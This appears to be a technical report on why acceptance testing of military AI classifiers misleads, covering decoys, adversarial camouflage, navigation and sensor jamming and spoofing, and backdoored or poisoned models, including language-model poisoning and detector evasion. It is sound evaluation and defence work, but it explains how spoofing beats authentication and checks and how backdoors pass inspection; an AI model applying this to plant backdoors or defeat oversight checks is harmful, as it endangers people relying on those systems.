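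Decoys can defeat a weapon even when its classifier works as designed. Suppose the classifier labels an inflatable truck as a military truck, and the weapon destroys it. If testers label pictures by what the object looks like, they will count the classifier's answer as correct.

Suppose the enemy has 20 real trucks and 40 convincing inflatable decoys, and the classifier labels 99.9% of each as military. Two-thirds of the weapons will hit decoys. If testers label the objects by appearance, the measured error rate will still be 0.1%. To count a strike on a decoy as a failure, they have to record what each object really was and whether the mission called for attacking it.

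Even with better labels, the failure rate depends on how many decoys the enemy builds. An improved classifier might accept 90% of real trucks and reject 90% of decoys. Against 20 trucks and 40 decoys, it sends 18 weapons at trucks and 4 at decoys, so 18% of the weapons are wasted. If the enemy builds 400 decoys, 40 weapons go to decoys and the waste rises to 69%. Testers can measure how often the classifier accepts trucks and decoys, but they have to guess the ratio of decoys to trucks. It seems better to report the two acceptance rates separately and let planners calculate the waste for different numbers of decoys.

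A disguise can lead a model to label a real threat as harmless. Reifschneider describes Houthi attacks in the Red Sea that used fishing boats packed with explosives. A shore camera that labels such a boat "fishing" identifies the hull correctly. In Reifschneider's digital tests, hull patterns hid some boats, but none of the 420 tested configurations made the model label a hostile boat as harmless. A physical disguise could do this without access to the model.

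Radar can reveal a boat that the camera has missed, since an alarm can sound whenever only the radar detects something. It doesn't help when the camera mislabels a boat, because both sensors still detect the boat. Reifschneider therefore compared each boat's label with its movement. In simulated attacks by boats labelled recreational, heading straight for the port at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast the boat was approaching caught 94% to 95% of attacks. A check on speed alone caught 12%. Raising an alarm on either check also flagged 4.9% of harmless traffic, and 12.3% of recreational boats.

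An attacker can still stay below both limits, but then needs about 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles. The defender may get less warning than that, since a late turn towards the port can reduce it to about a minute.

### Kosovo

Yugoslav forces used decoys widely during NATO's 78-day air campaign in 1999. They built dummy tanks and guns from wood, plastic and old wheels, and reportedly stretched plastic sheeting across a river to imitate a bridge. The campaign shows how hard it can be to count failures by mission outcome, even after a war. It isn't evidence about machine learning, because human pilots chose most of the targets from high altitude.

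At the end of the 1999 Kosovo campaign, the Pentagon estimated that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. That September NATO reviewed 181 reported tank hits and accepted 93. It attributed 9 to decoys and 19 to repeated strikes on the same vehicle, and couldn't confirm the other 60. In 2000 *Newsweek* reported that Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks. NATO's defenders replied that the Yugoslav army had removed wrecks before the investigators arrived, and that the review had also used cockpit video, satellite pictures and witnesses.

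By NATO's count, decoys accounted for only 5% of the reported tank hits, far less than the campaign's reputation suggests, though some of the 60 unconfirmed hits could also have been decoys. Even by NATO's figures, a commander who counted every reported hit as a destroyed tank would have overestimated the weapons' success by almost a factor of two.

### The missile-defence tests

The longest public dispute about decoys in testing concerns the US system that tries to hit long-range missile warheads in space. Without air resistance, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the interceptor has to use heat, motion and radar data to tell them apart. The system predates modern neural networks, but its testers had to decide which decoys make a test realistic.

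Two early flights, in 1997 and 1998, observed a mock warhead and about nine other objects without trying to hit them. The first attempts to hit a warhead, from 1999, used a single large balloon as a decoy, which looked much brighter than the warhead to the interceptor's sensor. Critics such as Theodore Postol of MIT and the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the programme had dropped the decoys that were hardest to tell from the warhead, and objected that the system had advance data on what the objects would look like. In their view, a successful intercept showed that the interceptor could steer into a warhead, but gave very little evidence of whether it could find one among good decoys.

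The programme's officials answered that steering one object into another at such speeds was unproven, so it made sense to begin with easy targets and add difficulty later. They argued that a country like North Korea would struggle to build convincing decoys and would have to flight-test them. They have also said that later tests included countermeasures. The Missile Defense Agency has kept the details of its decoys secret since 2002, saying that publishing them would help an enemy.

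It is reasonable to start developing a system with easy targets, but the early results mislead if they are presented as the success rate to expect against an enemy. Secrecy makes this hard for outsiders to judge, because they can count intercepts but can't tell how good the decoys were. In 2022, an American Physical Society study group concluded that no missile defence yet built had been shown to work against realistic long-range threats.

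There have also been too few tests to support a strong statistical claim, regardless of the decoys used. Even ten successful intercepts in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 26% against the kinds of target tested.

### Would these attacks work in war?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND doubted that an enemy could hide much from military AI with specially designed patterns. They attacked three aerial detectors with full knowledge of each, and in tests on a computer, detection fell to nearly zero. When they printed the patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, the patterns disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve them. They estimated that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft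 observe.

Shrestha and colleagues' simulation shows the same steep loss of effectiveness with height, but Du and colleagues lowered a detector's confidence from roughly 40 and 60 metres, beyond the limit that RAND found. Du's and RAND's results don't necessarily conflict, because altitude matters mainly by changing how much ground each pixel covers, and a sharper camera or longer lens can offset that. RAND was also considering surveillance, whereas a guided weapon flies towards its target, so a pattern that is invisible from a distance may become effective in the last moments. This would protect the target only if the weapon could still change its decision at that point.

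RAND's argument from video is weaker because it depends on each frame being an independent chance to detect the vehicle. RAND calculates that even if a pattern worked 99% of the time, a detector would recognise the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, often enough to follow it. But neighbouring frames aren't independent, so the detections might come in bursts when the angle changes, with long gaps between them.

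The RAND team also simulated radar reflectors. A reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut a detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. The team concluded that reflectors were a poor tactic, partly because they draw attention to the place the enemy wants to hide. That seems right for the simple placement RAND retrained against. Lemeire and colleagues' later result makes it less certain, because they searched for reflector positions that would fool the classifier, and an enemy could repeat the search after each retraining. Nobody knows yet how well either side would do outside a simulation.

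RAND's most general point was that cruder methods are often cheaper and work better. In a test of software that identifies speakers by voice, a sophisticated attack lowered accuracy from 82% to 70%. Slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%, and people couldn't hear the difference. Stein and colleagues' results with branches and netting also suggest that an enemy may never need an optimised pattern. This is a good reason to spend less effort on exotic attacks, but it doesn't give a buyer any reason to trust the random-sample estimate, which excludes the crude methods too.

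The RAND report recommends combining several kinds of sensor, since a printed pattern that fools a camera won't fool a radar. This should work well against hiding, but it does less against Reifschneider's fishing boat or a decoy that looks like a truck both to a camera and on radar. RAND studied only attempts to hide objects and left decoys to later work, so its doubts about feasibility don't apply to decoys.

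Sceptics also argue that an enemy would rather break into the computers. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) judges that cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs if the attacker has access. The National Academies agree that cyber access is the most likely route, but note that an enemy can still use camouflage and deception even when cyber defences are strong.

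There is little evidence from combat. Jamming has lowered the hit rates of some guided weapons in Ukraine, but DARPA, whose *SABER* programme aims to build a red team for battlefield AI, describes attacks on the AI itself as not yet practically demonstrated in operational settings. Laboratory claims of physical success also need scrutiny. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate, but its physical test used only a few samples, made by projecting images onto 3D-printed scenes and photographing them.

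Better trials wouldn't have to be very large. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that about a hundred pairs of photographs, taken from a fixed position with and without the decal, would distinguish their simulated success rate of 12.1% from zero. They suggest running this test outdoors with a full-size vehicle.

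## Jamming and spoofing of sensors and navigation

The truck classifier is only one part of the guided weapon. The weapon first determines its position, usually from satellite signals, and flies to an area that a planner has chosen. Its camera photographs the road, the classifier labels the trucks, a tracker follows one truck from frame to frame, and a guidance program steers the weapon towards it. Each step relies on the one before, so an enemy who corrupts a signal used in an early step can make the weapon miss without fooling the classifier.

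*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) simulated traffic in which a mirror made a car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, report an obstacle that wasn't there. The car braked hard and the car behind ran into it.

### How signals disappear or lie

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to at least four satellites. It needs four because it has four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error b of its own clock:

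measured distance to a satellite = true distance + c·b

Satellite navigation signals are weak, so a small transmitter can drown them out. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) describes a 2024 field test in Norway in which a jammer of 1 to 1.6 watts substantially degraded a receiver's position accuracy.

The damage depends on more than the jammer's power. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, estimate it with a formula that simplifies to:

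ratio under jamming = 1 / (1/R + J·κ)

R is the ratio of signal power to noise density without jamming, J is how many times stronger the jammer is than the satellite signal, and κ measures how much their frequencies overlap. Suppose R is 30,000 hertz and a jammer 10,000 times as strong as the signal spreads its power evenly over 20 megahertz, which makes κ about one in 20 million. The ratio then falls to about 1,900 hertz. An equally powerful jammer with a different overlap could do much more or much less harm, so a test report that gives only the jammer's power doesn't fully describe the test.

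Jamming usually leaves the receiver with a poor position or none, which the weapon can at least detect. Spoofing can make the receiver calculate a wrong position with high confidence, because the false signals are strong and their arrival times fit a different location.

Radar can also be jammed and spoofed. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) distinguishes noise jamming, which hides the echo, from deception jamming, which records the radar's pulse and sends back an altered copy. Delaying the copy by one microsecond makes a target seem 150 metres further away, and shifting its frequency gives the target a false speed. The copy can be weaker than the real echo, as long as it exceeds the level at which the radar reports a target.

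*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) distinguishes lidar jamming, in which a strong laser blinds the sensor, from spoofing, in which an attacker injects pulses that add objects to the sensor's data or remove them. Glare reduces the detail in camera images, as does sound that disturbs the camera's stabiliser, and projected light can make false objects appear in them.

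| Sensor | What jamming removes | What spoofing inserts |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Usable satellite signals | A false position or time |
| Radar | Echoes, under noise | Targets with false distance, speed or direction |
| Camera | Detail, through glare or blur | Projected shapes that look like objects |
| Lidar | Laser returns, through saturation | Points that form an object or mask one |

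Some of these attacks are more practical than others. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on autonomous vehicles, that lidar spoofing is hardest at close range, where a convincing object needs many points. Satellite spoofing is often accurate only to within metres. That would limit an attempt to push a car out of its lane, but a weapon may be sent much further off its route.

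### Correct labels from a failed weapon

Suppose that without interference the weapon reaches the right road 98% of the time, gets a usable picture on 99% of those flights and labels 99.9% of the usable pictures correctly. Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of about 97%. If jamming means the weapon reaches the right road only 40% of the time, overall success falls to about 40%. The classifier's natural error rate is still 0.1%, and rerunning the 2,995 trials would give the same result, because jamming doesn't alter recorded pictures.

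Spoofing can produce a worse outcome by sending the weapon to the wrong road, where it photographs a military truck from its own side and correctly labels it as military. A test of the classifier would count that label as a success.

Arriving in the wrong place can also make the classifier less accurate. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examined networks that identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images. On one collection, a network scored 63.3% even after the vehicle had been cut out of the picture, so it was relying heavily on the background. When the test scenes differed from the training scenes, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 points. Relying on the background would raise a network's score on a random test sample from familiar places.

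Learned navigation systems are also vulnerable to satellite spoofing. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) notes that a spoofer needs no access to the network that steers a drone, because the false data arrives through the satellite signal. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) limited its false positions to those that an autopilot's spoofing check would accept, and found that attacks on a learned navigation system were still feasible.

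The clearest recent measurements are of models that identify the type of interference, which could help a receiver choose a countermeasure. Heublein and colleagues recorded real jamming and spoofing at two outdoor sites in Norway in 2025, using a single antenna and, separately, a four-element array. They compared 17 network designs, then trained a model on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

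| Receiver and training site | Accuracy at site 1 | Accuracy at site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single antenna, site 1 | 99.56% | 37.19% |
| Single antenna, site 2 | 14.65% | 97.08% |
| Single antenna, both sites | 99.48% | 97.08% |
| Four-element array, site 1 | 99.53% | 17.01% |
| Four-element array, site 2 | 3.55% | 99.21% |

The second site had jammer types that were rare or missing at the first, and the model classified them as the nearest type it had been trained on. Part of the drop was unavoidable, since a classifier can't identify a type that is absent from its training data. But an enemy can build a new jammer, so the low figures are more relevant to a buyer. Training on data from both sites fixed the problem only for those two sites. Simulated training data were a poor substitute for field recordings and gave 37.8% accuracy on the Norwegian data. None of these figures measures how often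 a receiver lost its position, and a receiver might cope with a jammer it misclassifies.

### When combining sensors helps

A weapon can check its satellite position against inertial sensors, which track its own accelerations and turns. Suppose it has flown on inertial sensors for a while and its estimate has a typical error of 30 metres, while a satellite fix has a typical error of 3 metres. The standard way to combine them weights each source by one over its squared error:

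satellite weight = (1/3²) / (1/3² + 1/30²) = 99%

Weighting two position sources by their assumed precision works very well if both are as accurate as assumed. If the satellite fix is 500 metres off, the combined estimate moves by 495 metres, because the satellite fix is assumed to be more precise and so gets most of the weight.

A weapon can reject any fix more than 90 metres from its inertial estimate, about three times the combined typical error. This check stops a jump of 500 metres, but not a false signal that drifts by 50 metres between fixes if the inertial error grows back to 30 metres each time. Each false fix then passes the check and shifts the estimate, and after ten fixes the weapon is about 500 metres off.

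*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack of this general kind on self-driving software that combined satellite signals with other sensors. The attack exploited moments when the satellite input could dominate the position estimate. On six recordings of real sensor data, it shifted the estimate far enough to send the car off the road at least 97% of the time and into the wrong lane at least 91.3% of the time. A small position error is enough to take a car out of its lane, so these rates don't carry over to attacks that must make a weapon miss by hundreds of metres.

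Adding a third independent source helps more, provided the weapon doesn't just average the estimates. If it takes the middle of three position estimates along a line, one false source can't pull the result outside the range of the two accurate ones, but two false sources that agree can pull it to a false position.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated an attack that makes a car's camera and lidar agree on a false object. They added matching false objects to both sensors' data in 400 street scenes, and the detector accepted 342 of them (85.5%), including 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians. The false objects came from recordings of real cars and people, so a detector that rejected them would presumably miss many real ones. They didn't test the false lidar points alone, so it is unclear how much the false camera image contributed. They also edited data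 files, whereas a real attacker would have to make the false object appear to both sensors at the same time and place.

The rule for combining sensors also determines which attack is easiest. If the weapon strikes only when its camera and radar both detect a truck, an enemy needs to blind only one of them to protect the truck. If either detection is enough, one false detection can trigger a strike. The first rule seems clearly better for a weapon that may kill civilians, but a buyer should then expect jamming to cause more missed targets.

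A detector that combines camera and lidar data can fail when the data are genuine but out of sync. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in a widely used detector of this kind, it missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. This was a single illustrative scene, so it does not establish a failure rate.

The survey cites benchmarks in which combining sensors made systems more robust to attacks on a single sensor, and it criticises attack researchers for ignoring this. Of 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, researchers had evaluated only 4 against combined sensors. Many published success rates may therefore overstate how often the attacks would work against a well-designed weapon. However, *SoK* (2026), a separate review, concludes that current algorithms for combining sensors can handle neither attacks on the raw data nor disagreements between sensors that have already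 processed their data separately.

### Ten rounds and one jammer

Buyers often plan to make up for imperfect weapons by firing several. Suppose a unit fires ten guided rounds at one target and each has a 90% chance of working. If failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose the rounds never fail by themselves, but a jammer that is present 10% of the time defeats every round. Each round still works 90% of the time, but all ten fail together with probability one in ten, a billion times more often than if failures were independent.

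The shared cause doesn't have to explain every failure. If a jammer defeats all ten rounds 5% of the time, and each round otherwise fails independently 5.3% of the time, each round is again 90% reliable. The chance that all ten fail is about 5%.

Correlation between failures makes a mission less likely to succeed when the extra rounds are there as backup, but more likely to succeed when all ten rounds must hit. If all ten must hit, independent rounds succeed 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), while the rounds with the shared jammer succeed 90% of the time.

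This also makes a test misleading. A tester who fires ten rounds on one day has a 35% chance of seeing all ten succeed if failures are independent, but a 90% chance if they all depend on the jammer, even though all ten rounds are also more likely to fail in the second case.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of independent trials. If n rounds share the same conditions and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, the number is:

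effective trials = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten rounds count as ten independent trials if their outcomes are uncorrelated, but as only one with the all-or-nothing jammer, where ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.1, ten rounds count as about 5.3 trials, and no number of rounds fired under the same conditions can count as more than 10.

Suppose the maker fires 300 rounds without a failure, ten a day on 30 days, and the jammer is either on or off for the whole day. As with truck images from the same flight, only the 30 days count as independent trials, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. If nobody ran a jammer on any of those days, the 300 rounds give no information about jamming.

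More test days would narrow the limit only if jamming on those days resembled jamming in war. The 10% is a guess about what the enemy will do, and the enemy can leave the jammer on once satellite-guided rounds start arriving, as in Ukraine. If the jammer is on during an attack, all ten rounds fail. It is better to test with the jammer on and off and report the two rates separately. The US Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) already calls for tests against electromagnetic threats.

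A buyer can also reduce the correlation between failures. Suppose five of the ten rounds use guidance that the jammer can't affect, and each of those fails independently 10% of the time. All ten then fail only if the jammer is on and the other five fail by chance, a one-in-a-million event. Similarly, on a smaller scale, some drone autopilots carry several inertial sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so that one sound is less likely to disturb them all, according to Zhang and colleagues.

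### What the defences can do

Signal authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered it to civilian users since July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Some Galileo satellites send short codes, each computed from navigation data and a secret key, and publish the key later. The receiver then uses the key to recompute each code and compares the result with the code it received. A forger can't make a valid code before the key is public, and afterwards the message is too old for the receiver to accept. The codes cover the data of the satellites that send them and of satellites that send no codes. The European Space Agency reports that receivers in field tests distinguished genuine messages from altered ones.

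The scheme works only if the receiver knows the time, which the European Commission (2025) calls a key requirement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) exploited this requirement in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*. With a correct clock, a commercial receiver rejected replayed signals more than 30 seconds old. Once they had falsified its clock, it accepted a signal 150 seconds old, and a second commercial receiver accepted one more than two days old. The second receiver also authenticated forged signals for four invented positions.

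In these attacks, forged signals sent at the highest power setting worked consistently up to 4 metres and never at 7 metres or more, though Wang and colleagues expect stronger equipment to extend this range. Taking the time from a trusted source would block the attack. A weapon without a network connection avoids false network time, but its own clock drifts. If the clock gains half a second a day and the receiver tolerates an error of 15 seconds, someone has to reset it every 30 days. Neither authentication nor the encrypted signals that military receivers can use protects against jamming.

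Directional antenna arrays help against both attacks because they can reduce their sensitivity in an attacker's direction. A four-element array can cancel signals from at most three directions at once, and some of the Norwegian tests used eight transmitters. Heublein and colleagues used their array to track a jammer on a drone, and the estimated directions formed a smooth arc. They couldn't determine how accurate the estimates were because they had no precise record of the drone's path.

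Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so nobody can jam them by radio noise at the satellite frequency. Their weakness is drift. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant a, the position error after t seconds is:

error = ½·a·t²

If a is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Inertial backup may therefore be enough if jamming starts in the last minute of flight, but not if jamming covers the whole route. Spoofing can also introduce errors into the backup itself. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes aircraft systems that give priority to satellite positions, so false positions corrupt the inertial reference.

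Consistency checks are easy to run and catch crude attacks, such as those that make a position jump or a truck appear in a single frame. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) finds simple checks less effective against stealthy spoofing, and notes that small drones often lack the sensors for better ones. Weapons in a salvo could also compare positions, but this could fail against a spoofing technique cited by Wang and colleagues. It shifts the calculated position of every receiver in an area while preserving the distances between them, so the false positions would be consistent with one another.

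## Tampered models that pass acceptance tests

Camouflage, decoys and jamming are used on the battlefield, but an enemy can also attack the truck classifier years earlier, while contractors are still building it. The enemy can plant a backdoor that makes the classifier mislabel any truck carrying a chosen trigger. The classifier can still pass all 2,995 trials because it labels trucks without the trigger correctly.

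### Ways in

Few companies build a classifier from scratch. The maker of the truck classifier might start with a pretrained network, which someone else has trained on general photographs. It might then add truck pictures from public collections, pay another firm to label them and rent computers for the training. An enemy with access to any one of these steps could tamper with the model.

It is impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI. Anyone can publish a tampered copy of a public model under a similar name. An early study reviewed in the report found that a backdoor in a pretrained image classifier can survive when the next user retrains the classifier for a new task. The report also warns about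 badly configured cloud services and about employees who already have access.

An enemy could also tamper with a model through contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers of language models often get training data from outside contractors, whom an enemy could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack less than that of poisoning public web pages. It seems an enemy could infiltrate a firm that labels truck pictures in the same way, and every software update gives the enemy another chance to use any of these routes.

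An enemy who can tamper only with the training data has to rely on the maker's training to plant a backdoor. One who controls the training or the finished model can alter the network's weights directly, which leaves no trace in the data. An enemy can also hide a backdoor in the network's structure, but a buyer can catch this fairly easily by comparing the structure with the published design.

### What random tests catch

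As the National Academies expect, random tests are good at catching poisoning that lowers overall accuracy. If poisoning raises the natural error rate to 0.5%, the chance of 2,995 trials without an error is about three in ten million. Even at 0.2%, the chance is about one in 400.

A random test can reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger. If q is the share of ordinary pictures that contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of n random pictures contains it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a billion, a test of 2,995 random pictures has about a three in a million chance of including the trigger. A 95% chance would take about three billion pictures, or 95 years of testing at one picture a second. Even then, the tester would probably overlook the backdoor, because a classifier with a natural error rate of 0.1% would make about three million ordinary mistakes in the same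 test.

Like the hypothetical flaw hidden in 40 pixels, this backdoor barely raises the natural error rate, but the adversarial error rate may be close to 100% if the enemy can put the trigger on every truck.

The tester doesn't know q, the share of test pictures that contain the trigger, and it could be much higher. If one truck in a thousand carried the trigger by chance, 2,995 trials would have a 95% chance of including it at least once. The trigger could appear by chance if the model has a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is a natural feature of the scene, such as a car's colour. But a feature that is common where the enemy operates may be absent from the test pictures.

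### What a full inspection can miss

A buyer might hope to find a backdoor by examining the network itself. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no practical examination will work. In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a tampered model and a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly alter any input so that the model's answer changes. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detection program D:

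|P(D flags a tampered model) − P(D flags a clean model)| ≈ 0

An efficient program that flags 5% of clean models would also flag about 5% of tampered ones. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The broadest result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that any classifier can be tampered with undetectably if the buyer can only submit inputs and read the answers. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create but anyone can check. The tampered model departs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature. The proof rests on a minimal assumption in cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A buyer who can read the whole model might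 notice the part that checks signatures, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the tampered behavior.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple kinds of network, a buyer can't tell a tampered model from a clean one even with the complete network, the training data and the random numbers used in training.

| Type of network | Problem that must be hard to solve |
|---|---|
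| Random Fourier features, which feed the input through random waves | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, the basis of much post-quantum encryption |
| One hidden layer with random weights | Sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables |

In both cases the trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The guarantee for the second network is somewhat weaker, because a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks as the network grows, but not as fast as cryptographers normally require (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*).

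A buyer with full access to one of these networks can still measure its natural error rate and search for cruder backdoors, but no efficient inspection can provide good evidence that the network has no backdoor. Further training may not remove a backdoor either, since the 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that standard training no longer changes it, though a buyer would presumably notice that training had no effect.

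### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, and its strongest version doesn't cover modern image classifiers, which have many trained layers. The theorem also concerns small changes to digital inputs, which an enemy may not be able to reproduce by painting an object that a camera then records.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the Fourier-feature construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor provides. The key therefore gives an attacker little advantage against a classifier that is already easy to fool. The theorem is more troubling for a buyer who has paid for robust training, because a tampered model could look exactly like a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example close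 to it.

Bogdanov and colleagues showed that backdoors can also be undetectable in some networks with many layers. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing. But the result requires a first layer that is random and fixed, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor is also unusual in that it makes very different inputs look nearly the same to the network.

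*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to the truck classifier, because it uses standard pretrained image networks. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 at spotting the tampering, where zero means guessing. However, the tampering lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. A similar drop would make the truck classifier fail its 0.1% test, even if nobody was looking for a backdoor.

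Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the tampered network with a clean one with added noise, whereas developers normally deliver networks without it. This seems a serious gap, because a buyer could treat the noise itself as suspicious. Eggen and colleagues' own attack on similar networks had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an enemy who has access only to the training data is in a weaker position. If labelled examples can teach the network which inputs contain the trigger, a defender can teach another network the same rule by running the same training program on the same number of examples. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't be planted through their labels. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for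 the attacker and resisted reconstruction, which is consistent with this argument.

To use Kaneko's result, the defender needs representative examples labelled as having or lacking the trigger, which a buyer in peacetime doesn't have. It is more useful once the weapon has been in combat, when its owner may have pictures of trucks that it failed to attack for no apparent reason. The result also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a separate problem from noticing that a backdoor exists.

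### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer could in principle apply a defence to every model without first checking for tampering. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a faulty program that adds numbers, wrapping round at a fixed limit. Suppose the program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets the original sum wrong.

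The method works because the answer to one sum follows from the answers to other, randomly chosen sums. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of it work for tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. There is no obvious equivalent for truck recognition, because the label of one photograph doesn't follow from the labels of other, randomly chosen photographs.

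A more practical option is smoothing, which runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the answers. The 2022 paper shows that this can neutralise backdoors that need only a small change to the input, provided the buyer knows how small. The 2024 paper explains why smoothing is unreliable against a malicious maker, who can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, including the noisy copies.

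TrojAI tested repairs experimentally and scored them by fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the trigger's success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept)

On image classifiers, pruning suspicious weights scored 0.52. The best method reported, which corrected the network's internal signals as it processed a picture, scored 0.97. It was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them tampered, and used 300 clean reference pictures. A buyer with a single secret truck classifier is unlikely to have such a collection.

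A repair with a high fidelity score can also leave a usable backdoor. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 10% and ordinary accuracy from 99% to 96%, its fidelity is 0.87, but an enemy who uses the trigger still succeeds one time in ten. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely is still an unsolved problem.

### What the detection contests found

TrojAI began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. For each round, NIST and other testers built clean and tampered models, released some with labels showing which were which, and kept the rest on closed servers. Research teams submitted detection programs that had to estimate the probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor.

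The main score became the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random tampered model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in the network's weights, which worked best on small models. The more successful approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. Its best scores in selected rounds were:

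| Task | Date | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Inspecting the model is far better than waiting for a random test to include the trigger. But the share of cleared models that are safe depends on how common tampering is, so an AUC of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of them are safe. If one delivered model in 100 is tampered, a detector that catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would reduce the chance that a passing model is tampered from 1% to 0.11%. Only about 8% of the models it flags would be tampered. The reduction is useful, but the estimate relies on a guess about how often enemies tamper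 and assumes that the detector works as well against the enemy's methods as it did in evaluation.

The second condition is doubtful. Reese and colleagues found that detectors were sensitive to the trigger and to training settings such as the learning rate. The perfect score for language models came from a round with fixed phrases as triggers and backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. But a backdoor that works only half the time may still be worth planting in a weapon. When the testers tried the four detectors with perfect scores on models with less reliable backdoors, performance fell at worst to roughly chance. This comparison used only 12 such models, and in an earlier text round weaker backdoors had lowered scores only slightly.

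Clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these natural trojans. A buyer shouldn't dismiss such an alarm, since an enemy who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a planted trigger.

The image rounds are the most relevant to the truck classifier, but they support only the claim that inspection can find some known kinds of backdoor in similar networks. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that image classification dominates the field partly because public collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet make experiments easy to repeat. Thermal cameras, distant vehicles and military training data could change how well a backdoor detector works.

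### How little poisoned data is enough

Even a tiny share of bad training data can plant a backdoor in a model. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They gave larger models more clean text but kept the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

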